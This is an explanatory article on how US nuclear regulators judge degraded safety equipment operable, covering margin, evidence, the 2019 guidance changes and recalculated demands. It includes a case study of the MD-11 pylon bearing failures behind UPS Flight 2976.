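# Judging a degraded safety component operable because enough margin remains

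## What it means to judge a damaged component operable

Operators of reactors, aircraft, pipelines and other hazardous systems regularly find that safety equipment has worn, corroded or cracked. If they can show that the equipment can still do what safety requires, with some margin, they may keep relying on it while they arrange a repair. American nuclear plants call this judgement an operability determination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects those plants, has issued guidance on it for more than three decades.

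Suppose an emergency cooling pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute in an accident. It delivered 620 when new and 540 in its latest test. Its performance has declined but still exceeds the requirement, so engineers call it both degraded and operable.

The 500 is the *demand*, meaning the flow, load or other performance that the safety function requires of the component. The 540 is its *capacity*, the most it can deliver in its present state. *Margin* is capacity minus demand, here 40 gallons a minute, and the *safety factor* is capacity divided by demand, here 1.08. When new, the pump had a margin of 120 gallons a minute and a safety factor of 1.24. It has since lost about 13 per cent of its flow but two-thirds of its margin, so an operator who tracks only the flow will underestimate the loss of margin.

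The demand comes from a safety analysis, in which engineers postulate an accident or external event that the plant has to withstand, such as an earthquake or a break in a large cooling pipe, and work out what each piece of equipment must then do. The postulated event is a *design basis event*, and what the pump must do is its *specified safety function*. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), the chapter of the agency's inspection manual now in force, excludes from the judgement any design functions that neither perform nor support a specified safety function. Operators must also assume that the event happens. They cannot argue that a large pipe break is very unlikely this month, because "operable" means able to perform the specified safety function if the event occurs. Operability also depends on support systems, so a pump that can move 540 gallons a minute but has lost the emergency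 power it needs is inoperable.

NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), an earlier edition of the chapter, defines the two kinds of defect. A *degraded condition* is a reduction in a component's qualification or functional capability, for instance through ageing, erosion or corrosion. Wear inside the pump is an example. A *nonconforming condition* is a failure to meet the licence, the design codes or the operator's commitments, or a loss of quality through faulty design or construction. It need not reduce performance. A pump that delivers the full 620 gallons is nonconforming if nobody can find the required documents showing that its motor would survive the steam released in an accident. The operator must still judge whether that pump is operable, but has no damage to measure and has to reconstruct the missing evidence.

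### Why the verdict is yes or no

A component can be worn to any degree, but it is judged either operable or inoperable because the judgement determines what the operator must do next. An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of operating rules that name the equipment the plant must have operable. The core rules are called "limiting conditions for operation". *Operability Guidance*, a short public NRC page, repeats their legal definition as the lowest functional capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. If a plant does not meet such a condition, the operator must shut the reactor down or take the remedial actions that the specifications permit. Those actions usually come with a deadline, so the shift crew needs a yes-or-no answer to know whether a deadline has started.

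In guidance to all reactor operators, NRC (1991) stated that "indeterminate" is not a recognised state of operability, so a component is either operable or inoperable. An operator with no reasonable expectation that a component can do its job must declare it inoperable immediately, even though later study may reverse the finding. Without that rule, an operator could keep a doubtful pump in service for as long as the study lasted.

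Under the same guidance, operators declare a system inoperable once it can no longer perform with reasonable assurance or reliability, even if its capacity still meets demand at that moment. A pump that delivers 502 gallons today, after losing ten a week for a month, would therefore be inoperable. Reasonable assurance, the standard of proof, means high confidence but not certainty.

A yes-or-no verdict loses information, because the pump at 540 and the pump at 620 get the same answer although one is much nearer to failing. In 2015 the NRC addressed this with a second label, "operable but degraded or nonconforming". A component with that label met the technical specifications, and the plant could keep operating on the basis of the determination, but the operator had to review that basis frequently until it had made the repair. The label did not determine when or how to fix the pump. The agency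 had separated that question from operability in 1991 so that planning a repair would not delay the decision about safety.

### Outage time, waiver and changed requirement

The plant makes the operability judgement itself, through a licensed senior operator on shift, and NRC inspectors may challenge the decision afterwards. NRC explained in 1991 that if the component is degraded but operable, the licence already authorises the plant to run, and the operator needs no further justification. Three other routes, easily confused with this one, also let a plant run with damaged equipment. They become relevant if the flow falls further, to 480 gallons a minute, and the pump can no longer meet the demand.

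The operator may then be able to run for a limited time with the pump counted as out of service. Safety systems commonly have at least two trains, independent sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. The technical specifications typically let a plant run with only one of two trains operable for a set period, called the completion time. This permission depends on the other train, so nobody has to show that 480 gallons is enough, and the rule would be the same if the pump had been taken apart. The permission expires because the plant is not protected against one more failure during those hours or days. The aviation counterpart is the minimum equipment list, which sets out the items an aircraft may fly without and the conditions for doing so.

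An operator may seek a temporary waiver when the completion time is about to run out and the new part is still a day away. The operator can ask for a licence amendment if there is time, or for "enforcement discretion", in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the rule for a while. The NRC reserves this discretion for unusual circumstances, such as when a shutdown would bring no corresponding benefit to health and safety, or would strain an already weakened electricity grid during severe weather. An operator seeking a waiver admits that the plant does not comply and asks to run it anyway.

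An operator may use some arguments in a request to operate outside the licence that it may not use in an operability decision. In 1991 the NRC listed what belongs in such a request, known as a "justification for continued operation". The list included backup equipment, interim measures, remaining margin and the probability of needing the safety function. The same guidance forbade the use of that probability in an operability decision. The low probability of an accident can therefore support a waiver for the 480-gallon pump, but not a finding that the pump is operable. The NRC added that writing a justification did not amount to permission, and that some operators used the name for other documents, including the file that supports an ordinary finding of operability.

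Finally, the operator can change the requirement. If a new analysis shows that 450 gallons would be enough, the pump at 480 passes with a margin of 30, without any repair. The 1991 guidance allowed operators to resolve a defect this way instead of restoring the original design. If the change affected the technical specifications or raised a safety question the agency had not reviewed, the operator needed a licence amendment before running the plant with the defect. The operator still had to find the root cause and examine other equipment that might have the same problem.

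Changing a limit can be legitimate. Engineering codes for routine tests often set a stricter limit than the accident analysis, to catch decline early. Suppose the code limit for the pump is 560 gallons and the plant has written the code test into its technical specifications. At 540 gallons, the pump is below the limit, and under the current chapter the operator must declare it inoperable at once, even though it delivers 40 gallons more than the accident analysis requires. NRC accepts either a repair or an analysis showing that the loss of flow does not impair the safety function. After such an analysis, the operator may set a new test limit and judge the pump again. So delivering more than 500 gallons is enough to make the pump operable only if 500 is the limit the licence sets.

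### Why operators may rely on damaged equipment

Designers specify more capacity than a plant needs, partly because they expect equipment to age. The NRC wrote in 2015 that plants have design and engineering margins so that some loss of quality does not immediately cause the loss of a safety function. The plant would not benefit from this spare capacity if every departure from new condition counted as a failure. The agency distinguished the margins that an operator has committed to keep, in its licence or through a design code, from the extra conservatism that many operators add. Losing only the extra does not affect operability.

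The alternatives to running also carry risks. Shutting a reactor down means taking it through a transient, a change in power, temperature and pressure that other systems must handle correctly. The NRC asked operators in 1991 to work out the safest plant configuration "including the effect of transitional action". It gave the example of reactor protection systems, where operators may set a failed channel to its "tripped" position and keep running. The agency advised against doing so for long, because one further failure would shut the reactor down and put demands on its safety systems. Repairing the worn pump cuts its capacity from 540 to zero while mechanics have it open, and a rushed job may leave it worse than before.

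These risks explain why the practice exists, but they do not count in deciding whether a component is operable. The current chapter lists unnecessary shutdowns and transients as grounds for enforcement discretion, not for calling a component operable, and it gives no figures for how dangerous they are. The distinction matters because a shutdown also costs the owner revenue, and operators could otherwise cite the harm of shutting down as evidence that any pump works.

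Other industries also compare remaining capacity with demand, but under different names. In oil, gas and chemical plants, engineers do fitness-for-service assessments to calculate whether a corroded or cracked vessel, pipe or tank can safely stay in use. In aircraft design, the term is damage tolerance. Designers assume that the structure contains cracks and show that it will keep the strength it needs until inspectors find them.

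### How the nuclear guidance developed

The NRC issued Generic Letter 91-18 on 7 November 1991 because its staff had applied earlier guidance differently from one inspection to the next. The letter enclosed two new sections of the agency's inspection manual, one on resolving degraded and nonconforming conditions and one on operability, both of which drew on that earlier guidance. The agency revised the first section on 8 October 1997 to explain how its rules on changing a plant applied to degraded and nonconforming conditions. NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Resolution of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions* (2001) was a draft of a further update.

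The next steps were slower and more public. NRC (2005) describes a call for comments and a workshop in 2003, a second workshop in 2004, and meetings in 2005 with a task force of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. On 26 September 2005 the NRC replaced the two sections with a single document. It expected plants to keep using the term "GL 91-18 process", named after a letter that the NRC did not formally withdraw until May 2016. The NRC revised the document in April 2008 and turned it into Inspection Manual Chapter 0326 in January 2014, then amended the chapter in 2015 and 2017.

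The current chapter, dated 30 September 2019 and effective the next day, is a complete rewrite. According to NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019), the agency removed the material on corrective action, the distinction between immediate and prompt determinations, and the assessment of equipment outside the technical specifications, which was formerly described as "functional" rather than "operable". The agency also removed the definitions of "degraded" and "nonconforming". The chapter now mostly uses the word "condition", so the agency's fullest explanation of those two terms is in superseded editions.

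The manual's contents list of 28 August 2026 still dates the chapter to 2019 (NRC, 2026), although the agency reissued many neighbouring chapters in 2026. Operability judgements are routine. NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure in effect since 1 July, calls for inspectors at a site with one reactor to review 13 to 19 of them a year and allows 87 to 113 hours for the work, or roughly six hours each.

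## Deciding whether a defect puts the safety function in doubt

An operability judgement starts when plant staff notice something wrong through operators' rounds, log readings, alarms or the periodic tests that the technical specifications require. In the current Chapter 0326, NRC calls each finding a "condition". Examples include a drip under a valve, a missing certificate or a pump that delivers less than it did last year. Many conditions do not affect the equipment's ability to do what it must in an accident, so the first step is to identify those that might.

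### From a finding to a verdict

The licensed senior operator on shift first decides whether the condition has a "substantive" functional impact. NRC explains "substantive" only as "non-trivial". The impact counts if it would occur during an accident or at any point in the *mission time*, which is how long the component must keep working once the plant needs it. The operator bases the decision on what the crew knows at that moment. A log entry or a ticked box may be the only record of the decision, so inspectors may ask for the reasoning behind it.

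If the defect does not put the safety function in doubt, the component keeps its *presumption of operability* and the defect goes into the plant's ordinary repair system. If it does, the component loses the presumption and the plant must make an operability determination. In some cases, such as when a pump has no power or has failed a test in the technical specifications, the operator skips this step and declares the component inoperable at once.

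Under the presumption, equipment that has been declared operable counts as operable until contrary information appears. Without it, the crew on every shift would have to prove again that each pump and valve still worked, although the tests may be months apart. A component that loses the presumption may still be operable, but the plant can no longer rely on the last good test and has to supply further grounds for considering it operable.

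Those further grounds must support a conclusion of *reasonable assurance*. NRC tells inspectors to distinguish this from the presumption, which is only a starting assumption, because reasonable assurance has to come from evidence that the plant has collected. A component can meet this standard even if failure has become more likely, as long as the evidence still gives high confidence that it will do its job. NRC does not set a percentage for that confidence.

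While the worn cooling pump delivered 620 gallons a minute at every test, the crew could presume it operable between tests. Once the flow drops to 540, the pump is operable only if engineers can show with high confidence that 540 is enough and that the flow will stay above 500 for the whole mission time. Otherwise it is inoperable, even if they are still studying it.

The operator should assess the presumption that the component is operable "without undue delay". When information is incomplete, plant staff should collect whatever could change the answer and then decide promptly. Limited information is acceptable if it gives reasonable assurance that the component is operable. Engineers often draft the determination, but the senior operator on shift must approve it and declare the component inoperable if later facts undermine the finding.

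### What counts as evidence

An operability determination may draw on analysis, a full or partial test, experience with operating events, engineering judgement, or a combination of these. A test shows only what the component did under test conditions. NRC prefers tests in the configuration that an accident would require, but where testing that way would be unsafe, it accepts other configurations with pass limits extrapolated to accident conditions. It does not accept a pass obtained by repeating a failed test unless the plant has found out why the component failed. If a pump test gives odd readings with no clear cause, the plant must attribute them to the pump, not the gauge.

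Analysis can cover conditions that no test can reproduce, and plants may use calculation methods other than those used in the original design. Engineers rely on judgement where tests and analysis are insufficient, and this is the hardest kind of evidence for an outsider to check.

Operating experience is often a report that a part has failed at another plant. If the same part is inside a machine where engineers cannot see it, they can look for side effects that the failure would produce. Finding none supports a finding of operability. If the failure would leave no sign, they can compare the machine's running hours, operating cycles, maintenance and failure history with those of the other plant's machine. A formal defect notice from a supplier is stronger evidence. If the notice lists the plant and the part is installed there, the component may lose its presumption of operability even without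 symptoms.

The written determination must be clear enough for someone who knows the technical field to understand why the operator reached the verdict. NRC lists what it may contain, starting with the affected component and the *extent of condition*, meaning which other components may have the same defect. The document can then state what the licence requires, the specified safety function and how the defect affects that function. The last items are the verdict, the reasons for it and any compensatory measures, which are interim actions that keep the function available until repair. Engineers should consider every operating mode in which the plant needs the component, since the requirement may differ between shutdown and full power.

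These standards apply once the component is no longer presumed operable. If the operator decides that the presumption still holds, the plant's own procedures determine how much is written down. An inspector may therefore have the least to review when the process ends at this early stage.

### A diesel generator with a hot bearing

The NRC illustrates the procedure with an emergency diesel generator, which powers safety equipment when the plant loses its outside electricity supply. During a routine test, one of the generator's bearings runs hotter than usual, and the senior operator decides the presumption of operability still holds. The agency gives no temperatures, so suppose the bearing reads 180°F and the alarm sounds at 200°F. The generator carries its load throughout the test and the alarm stays silent, so the operator's decision looks sensible.

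An inspector then finds in the old test records that the bearing has warmed by four degrees in each of the last five monthly tests, a trend nobody had noticed. If each test lasts four hours, the bearing warms by one degree per hour. At that rate it would reach the alarm after another 20 hours, but the generator may have to run for 30 days, or 720 hours. The bearing might not seize when it reaches the alarm, but a four-hour test cannot show that it would survive the other 716 hours. NRC made a similar point in 2015 about a generator that passed its monthly test although vibration readings showed that it would not last its 30-day mission time.

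The agency's other example of an overlooked fact is a limit in the manufacturer's manual that is lower than the alarm setting. Suppose the manual allows continuous running only up to 175°F. The operator compared the reading with the alarm setting instead of this limit, which the bearing had already exceeded by five degrees. Establishing this doesn't require predicting future wear.

Calculations or operating experience could also overturn the operator's decision. Engineers might calculate that warmer cooling water would heat the bearing by another 25 degrees, to 205°F, on the hottest day the plant must be able to withstand. Or staff at another plant might report that an identical bearing seized after a similar temperature rise.

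Any of these facts could remove the presumption that the generator is operable, without settling whether it is. Suppose the manufacturer produces test data showing that such bearings ran for 30 days at 190°F, and explains that the 175°F limit protects the oil over years of service. If the bearing temperature is steady at 180°F, the plant has a good case that the generator is operable. If the temperature is climbing from 180°F by a degree an hour, the data help little, because the bearing would pass 190°F after ten hours. The operator would then have to declare the generator inoperable unless the plant could explain the rise or show that it would level off.

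The NRC expects an inspector who challenges the operator's decision to present "credible technical evidence" that is new or different from what the plant has already assessed, so unease about a hot bearing would not be enough to change the decision. If the two still disagree, the inspector takes the matter up with the plant's management and briefs an NRC supervisor.

### Why the probability of the accident does not count

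The NRC excludes accident probability from operability determinations because their only purpose is to decide whether the component would work if the accident happened. Risk analysts also consider how likely the accident is, so they multiply that probability by the chance that the component then fails.

Suppose a large pipe break occurs once in 100,000 years at a given plant. The chance of one in the coming week is then about one in five million. An operator could cite that figure equally for the pump that delivers 540 gallons, the pump that delivers 480, or a pump with no motor, so it cannot help anyone decide which of them works.

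*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how likely different accident sequences are and what they would lead to. Plants may still use it to decide how quickly they must reach a determination and make a repair, and to work out which components matter most to safety. If two components come into doubt at the same time, engineers can use it to choose which to examine first. Some plants also use it to justify longer completion times. However, NRC warns that a component that counts as available in a risk model may still be inoperable under the licence.

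The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, explains how a component can be available but inoperable. Plants often judge availability under realistic conditions and count a system as available if it is more likely than not to work. That is a much weaker standard than high confidence under accident conditions. In many plants, staff call a diesel generator available as soon as they have cleared its maintenance tags, but cannot call it operable until it passes its required test a few hours later.

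### What the agency changed in 2019

The 2015 edition of the chapter had a lower threshold. In it, NRC told plants to enter the process when they found a degraded, nonconforming or unanalysed condition that called a component's operability into question. The operator made an immediate determination from the best information at hand. If that determination needed confirming, a "prompt" determination followed, often within 24 hours, or within a few hours for the most important equipment.

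Since 2019, a component has kept its presumption of operability until it is "apparent" that a condition has a substantive functional impact. The existence of a condition is not enough to remove the presumption, and NRC adds that a question or concern does not automatically remove it either. NRC also dropped the prompt determination and its 24-hour benchmark.

The inspector's role also changed. In 2015, an inspector with information "reasonably indicating" a degraded or nonconforming condition had to tell plant management promptly so the plant could evaluate it. An inspector who suspected delay could challenge both the delay and the grounds for expecting the component to work, and the plant then had to produce the evidence. Under the current text, the inspector must bring technical evidence to challenge the operator's decision, and the plant must make a fuller case only once the component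 is no longer presumed operable.

In everyday use the two editions may be closer than this suggests, because the 2015 text also accepted a ticked box as the record of an immediate determination. But an operator who ticked the box then was affirming a reasonable expectation that the component would work, whereas one who ticks it today may be affirming only that the defect has no substantive impact.

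The current chapter also states its threshold in more than one way. One passage calls for a determination whenever a condition "calls into question" a component's ability to do its job, which is close to the 2015 wording. Under another, the presumption ends when there is enough evidence that the component "could or would" fail in an accident, a lower threshold than "apparent". The NRC inspection procedure that took effect in July 2026 repeats the "calls into question" wording and also tells plants to evaluate operability when a condition removes the presumption. An operator and an inspector who disagree about a hot bearing can each cite wording that supports their position.

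### How industry and inspectors responded

The nuclear industry had sought a say in the threshold for some years. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) lists a June meeting about the industry's plan to write its own operability guidance. By June 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had a draft, NEI 18-03. NRC's *Jun 28, 2018 NEI Operability and ICM 0326 Revision* (2018) contains that draft and a comparison of it with Chapter 0326. The agenda for a meeting two months later, NRC's *Meeting Between the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff and the Nuclear Energy* (2018), lists NEI as leading the main sessions on what should trigger a determination and how to write those criteria into Chapter 0326.

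NRC had its own reason to cooperate. It wanted determinations to be more predictable and consistent, and it tracked its progress towards using an industry document for that purpose. But it did not accept everything NEI asked for. In April 2019, in reply to an NEI presentation on operability and engineering codes, NRC staff repeated that they would keep the "more inclusive" definition of a specified safety function.

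Otto (2019), in *Summary of August 1, 2019, Meeting Between the NRC Staff and NEI*, recorded a further disagreement. NEI wanted the chapter to say "reasonable expectation", the phrase in the 2015 edition, because operators used it more often than "reasonable assurance". The final text kept "reasonable assurance" and told inspectors that operators might use the other phrase. Inspectors' own views are harder to establish because Otto did not describe the "numerous comments" on the draft from NRC's regional offices, where inspectors work. No member of the public commented at the meeting. NRC issued the chapter 60 days later and required no special training for it, according to the change notice.

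The case for the higher threshold is that a plant finds defects all the time, and a formal determination for each trivial one would take engineers and operators away from the serious ones. The threshold also prevents an inspector from forcing a formal determination on a hunch, and should make treatment more consistent between inspectors.

The main objection is that a rule protecting the presumption until an impact is "apparent" gives the operator little reason to search the plant's own files for evidence, while the inspector who must find that evidence has about six hours for each review. In the bearing example, the temperature records and the manufacturer's manual were in those files, and the operator had missed them. In the 2026 procedure, NRC partly addresses this objection by directing inspectors to check that plants look beyond a defect's most prominent symptoms and identify problems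 at an appropriate threshold. This helps only in the cases an inspector selects. In most others, the protection depends on how hard the operator looked before deciding that the presumption still held.

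## Stating what the component must still be able to do

Once a component can no longer be presumed operable, engineers have to compare its capacity with the demand on it. The worn cooling pump has so far had to meet only one demand, 500 gallons a minute, but real pumps often have several, because the same pump may be needed in more than one of the accidents covered by the safety analysis.

Suppose this pump is needed in two kinds of accident. After a large pipe break, the reactor loses pressure, and the pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute. After a small break, the reactor stays at high pressure, and 300 gallons a minute is enough. Pumps of this kind move less water against higher pressure. If the worn pump can deliver 540 gallons a minute after a large break but only 280 after a small one, it is inoperable, even though it passes a test at low pressure.

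### What the demand includes

The pump must meet the demand for its whole mission time. Suppose it has to run for 30 days, starts at 540 gallons a minute, and loses two gallons a minute with each day of running. Its flow falls to the required 500 on day 20 and to 480 by day 30, so it is inoperable despite its margin of 40 gallons a minute on the first day.

Engineers also have to account for whatever the pump needs to run, which can change with the season. NRC gives the example of a ventilation system that equipment needs in summer but not in winter. Electric heating that keeps pipes from freezing is needed only in cold weather. A plant can call the pump operable in January with a broken fan, but it must review that conclusion periodically and restore the fan in good time.

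An accident may damage the equipment that is supposed to respond to it. When a high-pressure pipe breaks, its loose end can whip round and wreck a nearby pump. The NRC calls this a *consequential failure*, and designers allow for the credible ones, for example by fitting steel restraints to the pipe. If a restraint has corroded so badly that the broken pipe would reach the pump, the pump is inoperable, even if it delivered its full 620 gallons this morning.

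A component's failure can also affect other equipment. A motor might do its job in the first hour of an accident and then fail in the steam. If a plant lacks proof that a motor can withstand accident conditions, and such a late failure is likely, NRC expects reasonable assurance that the failure would not disable other equipment.

Engineers need to consider several design basis events together only where the licence requires it. The operability judgement also excludes some legal requirements. For example, a station battery that does not comply with the rule on a total loss of alternating-current power may still be operable, because the technical specifications may not require it for that purpose.

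A demand can also go out of date. Teresa Konopka, a systems safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, gives an example in AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*. A team designing a new version of an aircraft was ready to keep the old spacing between two air data sensors, which earlier designers had chosen so that one bird of the sizes known to them could not hit both. Konopka looked up the birds that aircraft had struck in recent years and found that they were bigger than those designers had assumed, so the spacing was too small even though the sensors were no worse than before. A senior engineer agreed to increase it.

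### Test limits and accident limits

Plants cannot stage an accident such as a pipe break to test a pump, so they run routine tests and compare the results with a limit. The technical specifications sometimes directly state the limit a component must meet in an accident, as a flow rate, a valve closing time or a leak rate. Plants also follow a testing code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which defines a *required action range*, the range of test results for which the plant must act.

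The worn pump delivered 540 gallons a minute, which met the accident limit of 500 but fell in this range when the code limit was 560. Where the technical specifications incorporate the code test, the completion time starts as soon as anyone recognises that a reading is in this range. The code gives plants a period to analyse test results, but NRC does not accept that period as a reason to wait. The crew may recalibrate the gauge and repeat the test only after declaring the pump inoperable. If the gauge is obviously malfunctioning during the test, however, the crew may stop and fix it first.

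While the completion time runs, engineers can do the analysis the plant needs to set a new test limit. That limit should be above 500. If the gauge can read ten gallons too high and the pump may lose another 15 before the next test, the limit has to be at least 525, which the pump passes by 15 gallons. With a limit of 500, a pump that delivered only 490 could pass.

The pump may have been adequate throughout, in which case the plant has used part of its completion time unnecessarily. The benefit is that a plant cannot keep running after a failed test while its engineers look for an argument that the failure does not matter.

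### Recalculating the demand

An analysis can also lower the accident limit. Safety analysts usually build pessimistic assumptions into the original calculation, such as fuel that gives off more heat than expected. A "best estimate" method replaces some of these with realistic values. Suppose the pump has dropped to 480 gallons a minute. That is less than the 500 required under the original method but more than the 440 required under a best-estimate method.

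The NRC allows plants to use such methods in an operability determination without prior approval, because the determination only has to hold until the plant corrects the defect. To make the new method part of its permanent solution, a plant must follow the ordinary rules on plant changes and may need NRC approval.

Where a regulation or the licence names a method, the plant's analysis must be consistent with it. The method must suit the component, the defect and the plant's design, and approval at a similar plant is not enough by itself. The results must be in the same terms as the licence criteria, so engineers cannot use a figure for one measure of radiation dose to show that they meet a limit on another. Inspectors should consult NRC specialists when they review these cases.

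When engineers use a best-estimate method, NRC also asks them to benchmark it against the method in the licence, to make sure that it does not overpredict the component's performance. For the pump, they could run both methods on the same accident and trace the 60-gallon difference to particular assumptions. If better data on the fuel's heat account for 45 gallons and nobody can explain the other 15, a careful engineer would claim only the 45. The demand is then 455, and the pump has a margin of 25.

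This practice can bias the result because engineers recalculate the demand after the pump has fallen short. They know they need an answer below 480, and if one method gives 490 they can try another. They have little reason to recalculate the demand for a healthy pump, so an error that made the original demand too low is likely to go unnoticed, while engineers will find excess caution whenever they need a lower demand. Over many determinations, calculated demands would tend to fall.

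However, the date of the calculation does not affect whether 480 gallons can cool the reactor. If the original analysts overstated the fuel's heat, the reactor never needed 500 gallons, and shutting it down over the difference would achieve little. The benchmark also limits which methods the engineers can use, although it does not show how many they tried first. A plant could address much of the objection by choosing its method before the test, or by updating every assumption, including those that increase the amount of water needed.

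The NRC asks for something similar with earthquakes. Plants may temporarily rely on a seismic margin assessment, a more generous method for showing that equipment can survive stronger shaking than the original design required. If they do, they should base the shaking that the equipment must withstand on the newer ground motion estimates that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### UPS Flight 2976

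On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11F cargo aircraft bound for Honolulu lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. It rose about 30 feet and crashed in an industrial area beyond the runway. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents in the US, held a public hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026 but has not yet stated a probable cause. According to WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026), the NTSB's final report may not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

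An engine on an MD-11 wing hangs from a pylon, which joins the wing at two points. At the rear point, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, which is a ball inside a steel ring, or race. A bolt through the bearing connects the lugs to the wing. The bearing helps distribute the load evenly across the structure, as the investigator in charge explained in Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026).

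NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the race had split into two pieces. Fatigue cracks, which grow a little with each load, covered about 75 per cent of the broken surface and had started at a groove on the inside of the race. Both lugs had also broken, and FlightGlobal reports that investigators found fatigue cracks in one of them.

Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known since 2002 that these races could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces the history from the hearing documents. In the first case, the race had broken in half and the forward lug was bent, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the bulkhead, the fitting that includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. In September 2007,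 mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's aircraft, which had completed only 6,058 cycles (one cycle is a take-off and a landing).

Boeing's internal safety review board concluded that the 2007 case posed no threat to safety because a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. It reasoned that lug cracks showed almost no growth in its analysis, that the joint would hold if one of the two lugs failed, and that mechanics looked at the assembly every 30 months.

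All three now look weak. A lug had already cracked in service. The second lug was a safeguard only if it could carry the whole load after the first broke, and on Flight 2976 both failed. The inspections were visual, and mechanics recognised a broken bearing by pieces of the race sticking out beyond the lugs, so they could find the break only after the race had split and moved. By then the lugs might already have carried uneven loads for some time.

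Boeing wrote to MD-11 operators about the bearings in May 2008 and updated the letter in February 2011. By then it had received three more reports, one involving a deformed lug. In the 2011 letter, according to the NTSB, Boeing told operators of four race failures on three aircraft and said that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with a redesigned type that had no groove, but it did not forbid operators from fitting another of the old type. Aviation Week found no mention of lug damage in either letter.

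Boeing had asked whether the aircraft could fly safely with a broken bearing, but not what a broken bearing would do to the lugs. The answer to Boeing's question was yes if the bearing only had to keep the bolt in place, but it also had to spread the load across both lugs. A broken race could leave the bolt in place and still fail to spread the load, so the lugs had to withstand a load that their designers had not planned for.

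The aircraft's structural classification had the same gap. Regulators call a part a *principal structural element* if it carries a significant share of the flight or ground loads and its failure from fatigue could be catastrophic. Such parts need inspections or life limits to deal with cracks before they become critical. The pylon's supplier, Rohr, put the lugs in this class during the aircraft's development but left out the bearing. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* (2026) reports that a witness from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed that a bearing failure "does not directly result in failure of the aft lugs", but said it could weaken the lugs' resistance to fatigue and that the bearing therefore belonged in the class.

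The makers of this mount had once considered the neighbouring structure. *DC-10 Service Bulletin 54-48* (1975) covers the rear pylon bearings of the DC-10, the airliner from which McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11. Seven operators had found 11 cracked bearings on aircraft with between 1,500 and 8,000 flight-hours. In the February 1980 revision, the manufacturer warned that flying with a cracked bearing "could result in additional damage to the wing/pylon aft attach structure". Mechanics replacing the bearing were to check the bulkhead for damage and, if they found any, enlarge the hole and fit an oversize bearing.

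The DC-10 defect differed from the MD-11's. The DC-10 remedy was a thicker ball of more ductile metal, whereas the MD-11 cracks began in the race. The manufacturer also did not treat the DC-10 work as urgent. It only changed the work from "optional" to "recommended" and let operators do it at their convenience. Still, the bulletin warned operators about the surrounding structure, which Boeing's letters three decades later did not.

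### The inspection threshold

The lugs were also subject to a more thorough inspection than the visual checks, originally due at 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the threshold to 29,260 cycles for 104 of the MD-11's principal structural elements, including the lugs. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue-life calculation based on certification data, and the FAA approved the change. WTOP News reports that the new threshold let airlines do more major maintenance at the same time, so planes spent less time out of service.

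When it crashed, the Louisville aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, 1,143 past the old inspection threshold and 8,217 short of the new one. It therefore hadn't had an inspection that the original schedule would have required. Whether that inspection would have prevented the accident depends on how far the cracks had grown by the time it was due.

This new limit was also set by analysis, and comparing the calculation with service experience would have been an obvious check. AVweb lists five race failures before the request, at between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. WTOP News says seven had been reported to Boeing by then. Bearings had been breaking long before 19,900 cycles, and the lug that cracked in 2007 had reached less than a third of that. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

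### What Boeing, UPS and the FAA said

Boeing no longer defends the original judgement. According to STAT Times, its staff told the hearing that the bearing should have been a principal structural element from the start and that its failure could create an unsafe condition. The company has no record of the analysis it did after the 2002 report. Scott Hirsch, its senior director of fleet operations, could not explain how his predecessors had decided which failures to report to the FAA, but said all of them would be reportable today.

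UPS says it relied on Boeing. It reviewed both letters and concluded each time that it did not need to act. David Springer, its senior director of engineering, testified that the broken races had been damaging the lugs, and a colleague said that UPS would have been more concerned if it had known. In a later submission to the NTSB, UPS added that Boeing had put an enhanced bearing inspection in the maintenance manual but never in the approved maintenance schedule, which would have made the inspection mandatory.

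Chris Hentz, a vice president of the maintenance company STE San Antonio Aerospace, said that UPS had required its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. But he and UPS both pointed out that Boeing had given operators a mixed message by saying in the same letter that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient and that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted.

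The FAA's witnesses said that the agency had lacked important facts. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that the cracked lug in 2007 had not entered Boeing's process for reporting safety problems to the agency. Had the agency known, she said, the decision "might very well have been different". Another point concerned the inspection threshold, where an FAA witness said that the agency relies on the applicant for supporting data. The volume of reports may help explain why the agency lacked facts, since Boeing files about 4,000 a year and only 50 to 100 lead to a mandatory order. But the FAA had also received some reports directly from operators. Aviation Week counts ten earlier bearing failures, of which operators reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both and one to neither.

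Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told WTOP News that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed to the crash.

After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s, found broken races on three and retired the fleet. FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 under an FAA-approved Boeing plan. Operators must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, about two-thirds of the age at which the 2007 bearing broke.

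## Measuring the damage

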